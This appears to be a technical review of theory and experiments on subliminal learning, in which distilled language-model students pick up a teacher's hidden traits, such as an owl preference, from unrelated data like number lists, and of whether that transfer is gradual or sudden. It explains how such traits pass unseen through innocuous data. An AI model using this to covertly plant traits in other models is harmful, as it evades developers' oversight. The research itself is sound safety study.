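The surplus student units have no teacher unit to match, so they pick up noise. For a four-unit teacher, going from four student units to eight multiplies the final error by 2.7. But when Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of networks with S-shaped units, extra student units lowered the final error. In one run with two teacher units and five student units, two student units specialised on the first teacher unit and three on the second, and each group averaged out some of the noise. In linear and ReLU networks, extra units left the final error unchanged.

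Some of the larger students got stuck on a long plateau, with their units unevenly divided among the teacher's. The error there is only slightly above the best value, so the force pushing the student off the plateau is weak. Extra capacity therefore doesn't guarantee an early escape.

### The information exponent

The proof by Goldt and colleagues covers a fixed range of α, but a random student's initial overlap shrinks to zero as N grows, and an overlap of exactly zero stays at zero under the limiting equations. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, therefore studied how a student escapes from near-zero overlap when it has to find a single hidden direction. The label is f(z), where z is the component of the input along that direction, and m is the student's correlation with the direction.

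How fast m grows from near zero depends on the shape of f. For Gaussian inputs, any reasonable f is a sum of uncorrelated Hermite polynomials, such as z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent k is the lowest nonzero degree in that sum. Near m = 0, each example adds on average about (δ/N)·c·m^(k−1) to m, where δ is the step size and c is a constant.

| Exponent k | Example of f(z) | Average push on m | Examples needed, up to logarithms |
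|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³, ReLU | constant | N |
| 2 | z² | proportional to m | N log N |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | proportional to m² | N² |
| k ≥ 3 | Hermite polynomial of degree k | proportional to m^(k−1) | N^(k−1) |

When k = 2, m grows exponentially, as on the Saad–Solla plateau. When k = 3, the average push on m is far weaker at the start. Under this push alone, m would take about N^(3/2)/δ steps to grow from 1/√N. But the examples also push m at random, and over T steps these random pushes add up to roughly δ√T/N. This total must not exceed the initial 1/√N, so the step size δ can be at most about √(N/T). Substituting this into the first estimate gives T ≈ N².

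A small change to f can change its exponent. For example, z³ has exponent 1, but z³ − 3z has exponent 3, because subtracting 3z removes exactly the part of z³ that correlates with z.

For k ≥ 2, the student uses nearly all the data to reach a first visible correlation with the teacher. Going from there to almost perfect alignment takes a number of examples proportional to N, whatever the value of k. For k ≥ 3, this final stage therefore occupies a fraction of the run that shrinks as a power of N. That is much closer to a true jump than the logarithmic narrowing of the Saad–Solla plateau.

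Ben Arous and colleagues also tried a warm start, in which students began with a correlation of 0.5 instead of random weights. With 3,000 inputs and f(z) = z³ − 3z, the runs from random weights used 90 million examples. The students with a warm start converged rapidly in runs of 1.5 million examples, about as they did for f(z) = z².

### Ways around a high exponent

A high information exponent limits one particular training method, which uses squared loss and sees each example once. Each update in that method is linear in the label, and other ways of using the label can reveal more. In the earlier example, z³ − 3z, the label has no linear correlation with z overall, but it is above 2 only when z is above 2. Averaging only the inputs whose labels are above 2 therefore gives the hidden direction.

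Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, turned this idea into the generative exponent k*, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. They gave evidence that efficient algorithms need about N^(k*/2) examples when k* is above 2, whereas an exhaustive search needs only about N. They also found an efficient algorithm that succeeds with about N^(k*/2) examples.

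Ordinary training can apply such a transformation by accident. When a network takes two gradient steps on the same example, the first step changes the weights by an amount that depends on the label, so the second step depends nonlinearly on the label. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) gives training times of about N for a generative exponent of 1 and N log N for an exponent of 2 when each example is used twice.

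Reusing an example reduces the number of examples needed only if the learning rate is large enough. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) analysed a network with N inputs that updates its output layer at rate η and then its inner layer on the same example. For the target function z³ − 3z, the number of examples needed stays near N² while η is below about 1/√N. Above that, it falls as 1/η² until it is roughly proportional to N. In their simulation with 50 inputs, the number also stayed flat and then fell as η increased. Two students with the same data and number of steps could therefore end up on different sides of the threshold if their learning rates differ.

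Learning one hidden direction can also make another easier to learn. If the label is z₁ + z₁z₂, the student learns the first direction quickly from the linear term. Once it has learned z₁, the second term is effectively linear in z₂, so it learns the second direction quickly as well. A label of z₁z₂ alone has no linear term to start from. Training time depends on the largest jump in degree from the directions already learned to the next, which theorists call the leap.

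Some functions have generative exponents above 2. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives the example of z² exp(−z²), whose exponent is 4. But Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, point out that most such functions must be finely tuned, and that a small change often makes the problem easy again. They consider symmetry a more robust dividing line. If f(z) = f(−z), the hidden direction and its opposite produce the same labels, and learning typically starts only past a critical number of examples. Without this symmetry, there is typically no phase transition.

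This weakens the case for thresholds considerably. Language models train with cross-entropy loss rather than squared loss, and fine-tuning often repeats the same data several times. A high information exponent is therefore a poor reason to expect a long delay in a language model, and an unbroken symmetry is a better one.

### Wide networks

The results so far concern a few units or a single direction. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) gives the strongest recent result on wide networks, letting the width k grow in proportion to the number of inputs d. A wide network has too many overlaps to follow individually, so the paper follows their distribution.

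The student learns in stages. It learns the linear part of the teacher's output after a number of steps proportional to d, and the quadratic part after a number proportional to d². At this point, all overlaps between individual units are still small and follow a bell curve. Learning then plateaus until specialisation, when some overlaps no longer fit the bell curve.

The length of the plateau depends on r, the lowest degree above 2 in the Hermite expansion of the activation function. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. At a fixed learning rate η, specialisation should come after about

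k^(1 + r/2) / [η (log k)^((r−2)/2)]

steps, so doubling the width of a ReLU network makes the wait nearly eight times as long. Zhou and colleagues measured the onset for r from 3 to 6, in networks with up to 560 inputs and 560 units, and the times followed the formula closely.

The formula leaves out the noise from single examples. A cautious estimate that includes it requires a lower learning rate as the network grows, and the wait then scales as k^r, up to logarithms. The wait was shorter in the simulations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a student which has already learned the linear and quadratic parts keeps correcting random errors in them, which removes much of the noise. For ReLU, they estimate that this allows a learning rate about 75 times higher. Their derivation assumes this effect, but measurements of how far the overlaps drift on the plateau support it.

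According to Barbier and colleagues, specialisation at equilibrium occurs when the number of examples is proportional to d², which is enough data to determine the teacher's units. Gradient descent on fresh examples, with ReLU and a fixed learning rate, needs nearly d³. Almost all of the loss has gone by then, because the linear and quadratic parts account for about 97 percent of the variance of a ReLU teacher's output and only the last 3 percent depends on specialisation.

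### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data until much later, when its test accuracy suddenly rises. Grokking requires training repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, because with fresh examples there is no difference between training and test performance.

One explanation is that the network fits the training data in the lazy regime and only later moves to feature learning, which Lavie and colleagues describe as the network's kernel evolving towards the target function.

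A student with four weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂². The teacher's output is simply x₁, so the correct answer is w = (1, 0). The training set has one example, x = (2, 1), with the label 2. All four weights start at s = 10, which makes the initial output zero. The student follows the gradient of half the squared error, and weight decay shrinks every weight at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time. The solution is

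w₁ = c·sinh(2q), w₂ = c·sinh(q), with c = 2s² exp(−0.02t)

and q takes the value at which the student fits its example. As long as c is large, q is close to zero and w stays near (0.8, 0.4). This is the lazy answer, which divides the weight between the two inputs in proportion to their size in the training example. When c falls below about 1, q grows and w moves to (1, 0).

| Time | Test error |
|---|---|
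| 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.002 | 0.200 |
| 200 | 0.198 |
| 300 | 0.146 |
| 350 | 0.081 |
| 400 | 0.036 |
| 500 | 0.005 |

From t = 0.002 on, the student's output on its training example is within 0.15 percent of the label, so the later change cannot be predicted from the training error. The test error passes 0.1 at about t = 335. If all the weights start at 100 instead of 10, this happens at about t = 565, so the delay again depends on a logarithm, this time of the initial weights. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, and without weight decay the student would stay at 0.2 forever.

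Weight decay is the only way this model can move from lazy to feature learning, but larger networks may have other ways. The model does show that a student can match its training data almost perfectly for more than 100,000 times as long as it took to fit the data, and still change what it does on other inputs.

### From a small correlation to a visible trait

Applying these results to distillation is again an extrapolation. Here m is the correlation between the student and whatever the trait adds to the teacher's outputs. If m starts small and grows at a rate that depends on its own size, the trait stays invisible for most of the run and then appears quickly. As with a threshold in the amount of data, the student's loss would not indicate beforehand that the trait was about to appear.

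The length of the wait depends heavily on the exponent. If N = 3,584, the size of Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors, an unrelated student would start at m ≈ 0.017. With an exponent of 2, m would reach 0.1 in less than two time constants, which is hardly a delay. With an exponent of 3, N² is about 13 million examples, over a thousand times the ten thousand number lists in the owl experiment.

A student that shares the teacher's starting point skips the plateau. Its units already match the teacher's, so there is no symmetry left to break, and training begins from something like the warm start described by Ben Arous and colleagues. This would explain why training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano shifted another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, which on this account was still on its plateau.

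An experimenter could test this by mixing the student's initial weights with increasing amounts of noise before distillation. Each time the initial correlation falls by a factor of ten, the delay should barely change if the exponent is 1 and grow by a fixed amount if it is 2. If the exponent is 3 and the learning rate stays the same, the delay should grow about tenfold. A probe of the student's activations might detect the trait during the delay. With an exponent of 2, the logarithm of m would rise linearly with training time long before the student began to mention owls.

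A plateau seems unlikely for the owl preference, however. Liking owls and disliking them have opposite effects on the teacher's probabilities, so the training signal probably has no symmetry between the two. By the criterion of Defilippis and colleagues, even an unrelated student should then start learning the preference from the first examples. If so, a plateau cannot be why Qwen2.5 did not acquire it.

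## The case for gradual transfer near a shared starting point

The case for gradual transfer assumes that the student starts from the same weights as its teacher and that training is lazy, meaning that the student's weights move only a short way from that start. The student's output is then nearly a linear function of its weights, so learning has no plateau and doesn't require hidden units to specialize. The student gains a little of the trait from the first example onwards, and it gains twice as much if the teacher has moved twice as far from the shared starting weights.

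### What keeps training lazy

Let κ be the ratio that has to be small for the lazy-training condition to hold:

κ = ‖f(θ0) − y*‖ · ‖D²f(θ0)‖ / ‖J‖²

If a network's initial output is zero, multiplying its output by a constant s scales the second derivative D²f by s and ‖J‖² by s², so κ falls as 1/s. The weights then have to move only about 1/s as far to reach the same target, and over that short distance the output is nearly linear in the weights. Chizat and colleagues prove that over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/s and stay within about 1/s² of the path of the linear approximation.

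The effect of width depends on the factor a by which the network multiplies the sum of its m hidden units. If the initial weights are random and the units' outputs average to zero, κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(ma). With a = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network gets wider, so very wide networks are lazy. With a = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and even a very wide network can learn features.

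The same factor determines whether units can specialise. To change the output by a fixed amount, m units that all push the output in the same direction must each move by about 1/(ma). For 10,000 units and a = 1/√m, that is 0.01, or about one percent of the size of the initial weights, which is far too small for specialisation. A lazy student fits its teacher through thousands of these tiny adjustments, so the specialisation thresholds of the planted theory cannot occur in it.

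The boundary between the two regimes is also gradual. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained networks of different widths m on small pictures of clothes. They multiplied each network's output by the usual factor of 1/√m and by an extra scale s, and varied the output scale over eleven orders of magnitude. The boundary lay at an s of about 1/√m. When they rescaled the test errors and plotted them against s√m, the curves for different widths coincided. At a phase transition, the curves would have become steeper as the networks got wider, but they only shifted, so the boundary is a cross-over.

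Networks trained from scratch often do badly in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened version of VGG-11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. It classified 89.7 percent of the test images correctly after ordinary training, but only 61.7 percent after training with an output scale of ten million, which put it in the lazy regime.

Distillation from a shared start is a more favourable case because the target is close. If the teacher's weights are θ0 + Δ, the target y* is f(θ0 + Δ), and ‖f(θ0) − y*‖ is roughly ‖JΔ‖, so κ shrinks in proportion to Δ. Chizat and colleagues do not discuss distillation, but their condition implies that a smooth network of any width is lazy if its teacher has moved little enough from θ0.

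### One small step towards the teacher

The theorem of Cloud and colleagues concerns a student and a teacher that share their initial weights. A single, sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, reduce the argument to two equations. The first says how the teacher's outputs differ from the student's at the start:

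f(θ0 + Δ) − f(θ0) ≈ JΔ

If the student minimises half the squared difference, its first step is

δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. Taking the inner product with Δ gives

δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the step never points away from the teacher. The training inputs enter only through J, and the result is non-negative for every J, which is why number lists or random noise can work.

One more line connects the weights to the trait. Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step on some loss L, so that Δ = −ε∇L(θ0). The student's step then changes L by

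∇L(θ0) · δ = −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖²

which is never positive. Unless JΔ is zero, the student gets better at the teacher's task without any training on that task.

The first equation holds only if the student and teacher share a starting point. Otherwise, the difference in outputs also includes the networks' initial differences, and the student's J is not the teacher's. The step must also be small enough to ignore curvature.

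The theorem does not specify how much of the trait the student acquires. If the teacher's outputs on the training inputs barely differ from the student's, ‖JΔ‖² is close to zero and so is the transfer. The theorem also does not apply to each trait separately. When developers fine-tune a teacher for several purposes at once, the student moves towards the sum of all the changes, and a trait that makes up a small part of that sum could become weaker.

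The theorem also does not strictly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher's preference came from a prompt and Δ was zero. The argument applies only if some small change in the weights would have had about the same effect on the outputs as the prompt. That seems plausible, but the theorem does not show it.

If J never changed, the argument would extend to any number of steps. After t steps, the student would have moved by

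[I − (I − ηJᵀJ)^t]Δ

When the learning rate η is small, the student gets closer to the teacher with every step. In each direction in which the data vary, it closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap per step, so it learns fastest at the start. On the plateaus that Saad and Solla describe, by contrast, the student's units stay nearly alike for most of the run.

### A linear student with a thousand weights

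A linear example shows how the amount of data affects transfer. Each network outputs the inner product of its weights with the input. The teacher's weights are w₀ + Δ, with d = 1,000 components, and the student starts at w₀. The student is trained by gradient descent on the teacher's exact outputs for n random Gaussian inputs until it matches all of them.

Every gradient step is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the student moves only within their span. By the end of training, the student matches the teacher on every input, so any remaining difference between them is perpendicular to all the inputs. The student has therefore moved by PΔ, the projection of Δ onto the span of the data. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved the corresponding result for linear classifiers that start at zero and train on the teacher's probabilities.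 *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends it to students that start away from zero.

If the trait is a score linear in the weights, g · w for some fixed direction g, then the teacher gains g · Δ and the student gains g · PΔ. Random inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so P averages to n/d times the identity matrix, and the student's gain is on average n/d times the teacher's.

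| Examples n | Average share of the trait's gain | Standard deviation, for a trait along Δ | Typical angle between the student's movement and Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.3 points | 72° |
| 250 | 25% | 1.9 points | 60° |
| 500 | 50% | 2.2 points | 45° |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 0° |

The share transferred grows linearly with the number of examples n until it reaches 100 percent at n = d, and then stays there. The kink at n = d, where transfer is complete, is the curve's only singular point. If d is 1,000, a pilot run on 100 examples would show a tenth of the final effect.

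Behaviour would follow a slightly different curve. If the linear rule applies to the log-odds of naming an owl, and the probability rises from 12 percent without a biased teacher to 60 percent with the full data, then a tenth of the data would give about 15 percent, a quarter 20 percent and half 31 percent. The curve steepens as it rises, but the pilot run would still show a difference if the developer collected a few thousand answers.

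An individual run can differ a lot from the average if the trait is only weakly related to Δ. When the cosine of the angle between g and Δ is 0.1, the average share at n = 100 is still 10 percent, but its standard deviation is about 9.5 percentage points, so some students would acquire none of the trait and others twice the expected amount. Researchers who trained only one student at each data size could mistake this scatter for a sudden onset.

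Noise in the teacher's outputs adds a different kind of scatter. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated its effect for large d. When n is below d, noise with variance σ² adds an average squared error of σ²n/(d − n) to the student's weights. For d = 1,000, that is σ² at n = 500 and 9σ² at n = 900, and it grows without limit as n approaches d. The average share of the trait remains n/d because the noise averages to zero. Hard distillation is similarly noisy, so a student that fits its data exactly could behave most erratically near the kink. A penalty on large weights reduces the problem.

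The formula underestimates transfer in language models. Ten thousand number lists of a hundred tokens each contain about a million sampled tokens, while Qwen2.5-7B has seven billion weights. If the gradients pointed in random directions, the student would receive about 0.014 percent of the trait's gain, too little to notice. Actual students gain far more, so if the linear picture is right, their gradients must concentrate in the few directions that matter for the trait. The lack of a threshold therefore carries over from the example, but the rate n/d does not.

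### A preference for small changes

A forum reply to Cloud and colleagues' work offers another explanation of why the student acquires the teacher's preference. Many models would fit the number lists equally well, including some that like owls and some that dislike them. Gradient descent tends to find the solution whose weights have the smallest norm. Since gradient descent also produced the teacher, the owl-loving solution probably has the smaller norm. In a different model family, the smallest-norm solution might prefer dolphins, which would explain why transfer between families fails.

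This idea holds exactly in the linear example. Hastie and colleagues show that gradient descent on a least-squares loss, starting from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest norm. For a student that starts at w₀, it ends at the smallest *change* from w₀ that fits the data, and that change is PΔ. The student resembles its teacher because the teacher's change produced the data. This doesn't require the weights themselves to be small.

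The two versions make different predictions. According to the forum reply, a trait that developers had to reinforce heavily would not transfer, because it would no longer be a small-norm solution. In the linear example, a larger Δ increases the student's absolute gain and leaves the share at n/d. Small nonlinear networks behave in a way that is between the two. Zhang and Chen trained teachers on handwritten digits with increasing learning rates, and the students' accuracy rose as the teachers moved further from the shared start, then fell as they moved further still. This partly agrees with the forum reply, but Zhang and Chen attribute the fall to the failure of the linear approximation.

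### How random noise can teach digits

In a small experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits. The student never saw a digit or any of the teacher's digit scores. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives how this works.

The network has a shared backbone, which turns an input x into internal features g(x), and two linear heads that read those features:

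z(x) = W_z g(x) and h(x) = W_h g(x)

Here z holds ten class scores, one for each digit, and h holds the auxiliary outputs. The teacher trains on labelled digits through z only. Its auxiliary head isn't trained, but h still changes because the backbone changes. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains only to match the teacher's h on random noise.

Let u be a noise input and o a digit. Write J_z and J_h for the derivatives of the two sets of outputs with respect to the weights. One student step on u changes the class scores for o by

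Δz(o) = −ηK[h_S(u) − h_T(u)], where K = J_z(o)J_h(u)ᵀ

and h_S and h_T are the student's and the teacher's auxiliary outputs. The matrix K is a cross-task kernel, a neural tangent kernel that connects one head's training to the other head's output.

Suppose next that the teacher has taken a single step, with learning rate η_T, on the digit o. Let e be the gradient of its loss with respect to the class scores, so that −e raises the score of the correct digit and lowers the others. To first order, the mismatch in the auxiliary outputs is then

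h_S(u) − h_T(u) ≈ η_T Kᵀe

and substituting this into the previous equation gives

Δz(o) ≈ −ηη_T KKᵀe

A matrix of the form KKᵀ is positive semi-definite, so v · KKᵀv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The student's class scores therefore never move against −e, the direction in which the teacher learned. This is the one-step theorem applied to outputs instead of weights.

The heads share no weights with each other, so only the backbone contributes to K. If J_g is the derivative of the features with respect to the backbone's weights, and K_g = J_g(o)J_g(u)ᵀ, then K = W_z K_g W_hᵀ and

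Δz(o) ≈ −ηη_T W_z K_g (W_hᵀW_h) K_gᵀ W_zᵀ e

For a backbone with one layer of ReLU units, K_g is a diagonal matrix. Its entry is 1 + o · u for each hidden unit that is active on both the digit and the noise, and zero for every other unit. The inner product o · u is negative about as often as it is positive, but K_g appears twice in the formula, so the sign cancels. A student can therefore still learn digits from noise that has no correlation with them, as long as the noise activates some of the same hidden units.

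The matrix W_hᵀW_h in the middle has a rank no higher than the number of auxiliary outputs. With one auxiliary output, a noise input can move the ten class scores along only one line. With many random auxiliary outputs, W_hᵀW_h is close to a multiple of the identity, so it blocks no direction. Li and colleagues call the rank limit a bottleneck, but it applies to each noise input separately. Another noise input activates different hidden units and moves the scores along a different line, so a student with a single auxiliary output could in principle learn all ten digits from enough noise. A small auxiliary head should therefore slow transfer without setting a fixed limit on it.

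For language models, Li and colleagues compare the auxiliary head to the layer that turns internal features into scores for every token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, while internal vectors have a few thousand components, so the layer's rank is not a limit. They also treat this layer's weights as random, which is less convincing because pretraining has shaped them.

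### Varying the auxiliary outputs and the inputs

Li and colleagues tested the derivation on a network with 100 hidden units. The teacher recognised 96.4 percent of the test digits. With 20 auxiliary outputs and five passes through Gaussian noise, the student reached 75.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent before training. A student that updated only its backbone still reached 73.1 percent. One that updated only its auxiliary head stayed at 8.4 percent, as it had to, because its class scores could not change. (Without a shared start, accuracy was 9.5 percent.)

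They then varied the number of auxiliary outputs from 1 to 100, with three random seeds for each setting. Accuracy rose steeply between 1 and 10 outputs and levelled off somewhere between 5 and 10, whether the student minimised squared error or a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Accuracy reached only about 83 percent even without a bottleneck.

Li and colleagues later refer to a "sharp threshold" in their small models, in contrast to the smooth decline they saw when they masked parts of Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors. The digit results don't establish a threshold in the physicists' sense. The linear example also produces a steep rise followed by a plateau, which occurs when more data add no new directions. The sweep used only one network size, so it cannot show whether the rise sharpens with size.

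Transfer also depended on the type of input. It was strongest with uniform and Gaussian noise and weaker with real digit images. Images with shuffled pixels or a constant grey input did even worse or failed. Li and colleagues conclude that good inputs have to be broad, meaning that they excite many directions in the backbone. This explains why the constant input did poorly, since it keeps activating the same hidden units. It explains the result for shuffled images less well, because they vary in at least as many directions as the originals. The inputs' overlap with the digits must also matter.

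A similar test on Qwen2.5-7B used a teacher prompted to love cats. Students named cats in 90.8 percent of their answers after training on the teacher's number lists, 63.1 percent after training on its replies to random strings of English words, and 34.3 percent after training on its answers to medical questions. The rate without a biased teacher was about 3 percent. Li and colleagues again attribute the differences to the breadth of the inputs. But the medical prompts came from a pool of just 30 questions, so the lower rate may reflect repetition more than subject matter. All three students acquired some of the preference, as the gradual view would predict, but comparing input types cannot show whether there is a threshold in the amount of data.

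### What changes over many steps

The derivation assumes the teacher takes one step on one digit. Real teachers take thousands of steps on many digits, and Li and colleagues show that this splits the student's update into three parts. The first is still positive semi-definite and pushes the student towards what the teacher learned from that digit. The second comes from drift, because the derivatives at the student's current weights no longer equal those along the teacher's path. The third comes from the teacher's steps on other images.

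The last two parts can be larger than the first, and they can have either sign. Li and colleagues argue that they behave like zero-mean noise, so the helpful part outweighs them over many steps. The derivation doesn't prove this assumption. Steps on other images of the same digit, for example, probably help the student systematically. In their 1,500-step run, the push towards the correct answers was noisy but persistently positive.

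Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the alignment more closely in a network with two hidden layers and three auxiliary outputs. At each step, they compared the gradient the student followed with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. Over 100 random seeds, the students' accuracy averaged 55 percent and ranged from 26 to 76 percent.

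The two gradients were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78 percent of the steps. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.002, so the measured average was about four times the level expected by chance. Movement in a consistent direction adds up in proportion to the number of steps, whereas random movement grows only with the square root of that number.

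Kitkana and Arora then removed the aligned component from each step where it was positive. Average accuracy fell to 10 percent, which is chance level for ten digits, but the student still matched the teacher's auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the weak alignment causes the transfer. The drop may overstate the effect somewhat, because they left unchanged the steps with negative alignment, which worked against digit recognition.

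Digit recognition improved fastest early in training, when alignment was also strongest, with no initial plateau. That fits the linear picture, in which each step closes a fraction of the remaining gap. A weaker intervention, *liminal training*, produced what could look like a late onset. It adds a penalty that holds the student's outputs close to those of the original model and then fades out. The student progressed more slowly at first, but learning sped up as the penalty faded, and final accuracy still reached 49 percent. The training schedule can thus delay a trait without any critical point in the network.

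However, one step at the start is a poor guide to the whole run. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) scores training examples by their preference gap, which indicates how strongly they favour the teacher's trait, and compares the scores with the student's response. The predicted effect of a single step closely matched the measured one, so the first-order calculation was sound. But the scores had a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.27 with the one-step effects, compared with 0.77 to 0.85 with the accumulated change after 200 steps. Part of that difference is statistical, because the long runs compared averages over ten groups of examples, and averaging reduces noise. The one-step effects also sometimes rose and sometimes fell as training changed the student, which would not happen if J were fixed.

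The choice of optimiser is a more awkward problem for the theorem, which is proved for plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, and a rescaled step can point away from the teacher even when the original gradient step would not. This suggests that transfer should be more reliable with plain gradient descent, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the opposite in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Students that used low-rank fine-tuning with Adam picked up the teacher's preference, while those that used plain gradient descent did not, even when they reached a similarly low loss. The result is consistent with the theorem, which allows the movement towards the trait to be arbitrarily small, but the theorem doesn't explain the difference.

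Other experiments go beyond the theorem's conditions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer without adaptive optimisers or low-rank fine-tuning, and even between models with different initial weights. A shared start is enough for the one-step argument, but transfer can also happen without one, and the proof gives no reason to expect transfer to be gradual in those cases.

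## What solvable models of transfer and distillation predict

Physicists and statisticians have also solved models in which a student inherits something from a previously trained network. Several papers on these models report a phase transition, but the term has two meanings. In some papers, it is the point where reusing an earlier network stops harming the new one and starts helping it, which can happen wherever two smooth curves cross. In others, it is a kink or jump in the student itself, and only this kind could make an unwanted trait appear suddenly.

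### When copied weights help

*Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) studies two related tasks, each with its own planted teacher. The similarity ρ of the tasks is the cosine of the angle between the teachers' weight vectors. A source model is trained on α_s examples per weight. The target model copies a random share q of the source model's weights, freezes them, and fits its remaining weights to α_t target-task examples per weight. As ρ varies, the value of q that gives the lowest error on new target data jumps.

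Let the label be φ(z), where z is the input's component along the teacher. For linear regression without a penalty on large weights, and with both sample ratios above 1, copying helps exactly when

ρ > 1 − (v/2c²) · [1/(α_t − 1) − 1/(α_s − 1)]

Here c = E[zφ(z)] is the strength of the linear part of the labels, and v = E[φ(z)²] − c² is the variance that no linear model can fit. For ReLU labels, c is 1/2 and v is 1/4. With α_t = 2 and α_s = 4, the critical similarity is 1 − ½ · (1 − 1/3) = 2/3. As similarity rises past this value, the best target model switches from copying no weights to copying all of them.

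The errors themselves do nothing unusual at 2/3. A target model that copies nothing has an error of v + v/(α_t − 1), which is 0.5 at any similarity. A model that copies everything has an error of v + D, where

D = v/(α_s − 1) + 2c²(1 − ρ)

This gives 0.533 at ρ = 0.6 and 0.483 at ρ = 0.7, on a straight line that crosses 0.5 at ρ = 2/3. For a partial copy, the error is (v + qD) · α_t/(α_t − 1 + q). It rises steadily with q if D(α_t − 1) − v is positive and falls steadily if it is negative, so the best q is always 0 or 1. The developer's best choice of q therefore jumps as ρ changes, although any student with q fixed in advance changes smoothly.

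Simulations with 2,500 weights showed the same jump in the best q for classification and for models with a weight penalty. But the source model never labels data in this setup, and the only outcome is performance on the target task, so the setup has no side effect for a student to pick up.

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, map where transfer harms a deep linear network. They pretrain the network on unlimited source data, in the feature-learning regime, which reduces its features to a single direction. They then retrain only the last layer on n target examples with d inputs and label noise of variance σ². If θ is the angle between the two tasks, the retrained network keeps an error of sin²θ, however much data it gets, because its one feature cannot turn. With α = n/d, the advantage over a network trained from scratch is

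(1 − α) + ασ²/(1 − α) − sin²θ for α < 1

σ²/(α − 1) − sin²θ for α > 1

When θ = 30° and σ = 0.2, the network trained from scratch has an error of 0.54 at α = 0.5 and the retrained one 0.25, so transfer lowers the error by 0.29. At α = 2, training from scratch brings the error down to 0.04, and transfer raises it by 0.21. Transfer switches from helping to hurting at α = 1.16, where both error curves are smooth. The only singular point is α = 1, where label noise greatly increases the error of the network trained from scratch, as in the earlier linear example. Transfer therefore looks helpful there even if the two tasks have nothing in common.

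Fine-tuning every layer gives a different result. For α up to 1, the advantage is (1 − α)(2cos θ − 1), which changes sign smoothly at θ = 60°. Beyond α = 1 it is exactly zero, because the target data then determine the network completely, regardless of its starting point. This is a real kink in the student, at the same n = d as in the linear example of transfer from a shared start. In this model, though, the student loses what it inherited gradually as α increases, and the kink marks the point where none of it is left.

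Tahir and colleagues also tested retraining the last layer of ReLU networks, using a source teacher that lacked some of the target teacher's units. The boundary between helpful and harmful transfer was close to the prediction from the same reasoning, especially with a lot of target data.

Neither of these models has a nonlinear hidden layer that can be analyzed mathematically. *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit* (Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) analyzes networks that do, with width comparable to the number of examples. A penalty (γ/2)‖w_s − w_t‖² ties the target network's first-layer weights w_t to the source network's weights w_s. At γ = 0 the target network learns from scratch, and as γ grows its first layer freezes at the source weights. One order parameter rescales a kernel between source and target inputs, and transfer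 works through this kernel.

The test error varied smoothly with γ. In a task pair built from handwritten characters, tighter coupling improved performance until the benefit levelled off. In a pair built from small photographs, an intermediate coupling worked best for the smaller network. Transfer improved performance by less than 2 percent when the hidden layer was about ten times as wide as the number of source examples, and it had no effect in the lazy, infinitely wide limit.

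At first sight this contradicts the case for gradual transfer, which relies on lazy training. But Ingrosso and colleagues pass on only first-layer weights and train each output layer separately. The target network can therefore gain only from features that source training has changed, and in the lazy limit those changes vanish. A distilled student imitates its teacher's outputs, which lazy training can still change. (Very wide networks can also transfer features if they are set up to learn them, as *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) describes.)

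### How a student inherits its teacher's caution

Saglietti and Zdeborová (2020), in *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation*, study transfer through soft distillation rather than copied weights. The data form two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one with a fifth of the points, and the task is to identify which cloud a point belongs to. The teacher is a linear classifier trained on the true labels with a penalty on large weights. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the same points, with almost no penalty of its own. Half of the student's weights are fixed at zero, so it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly.

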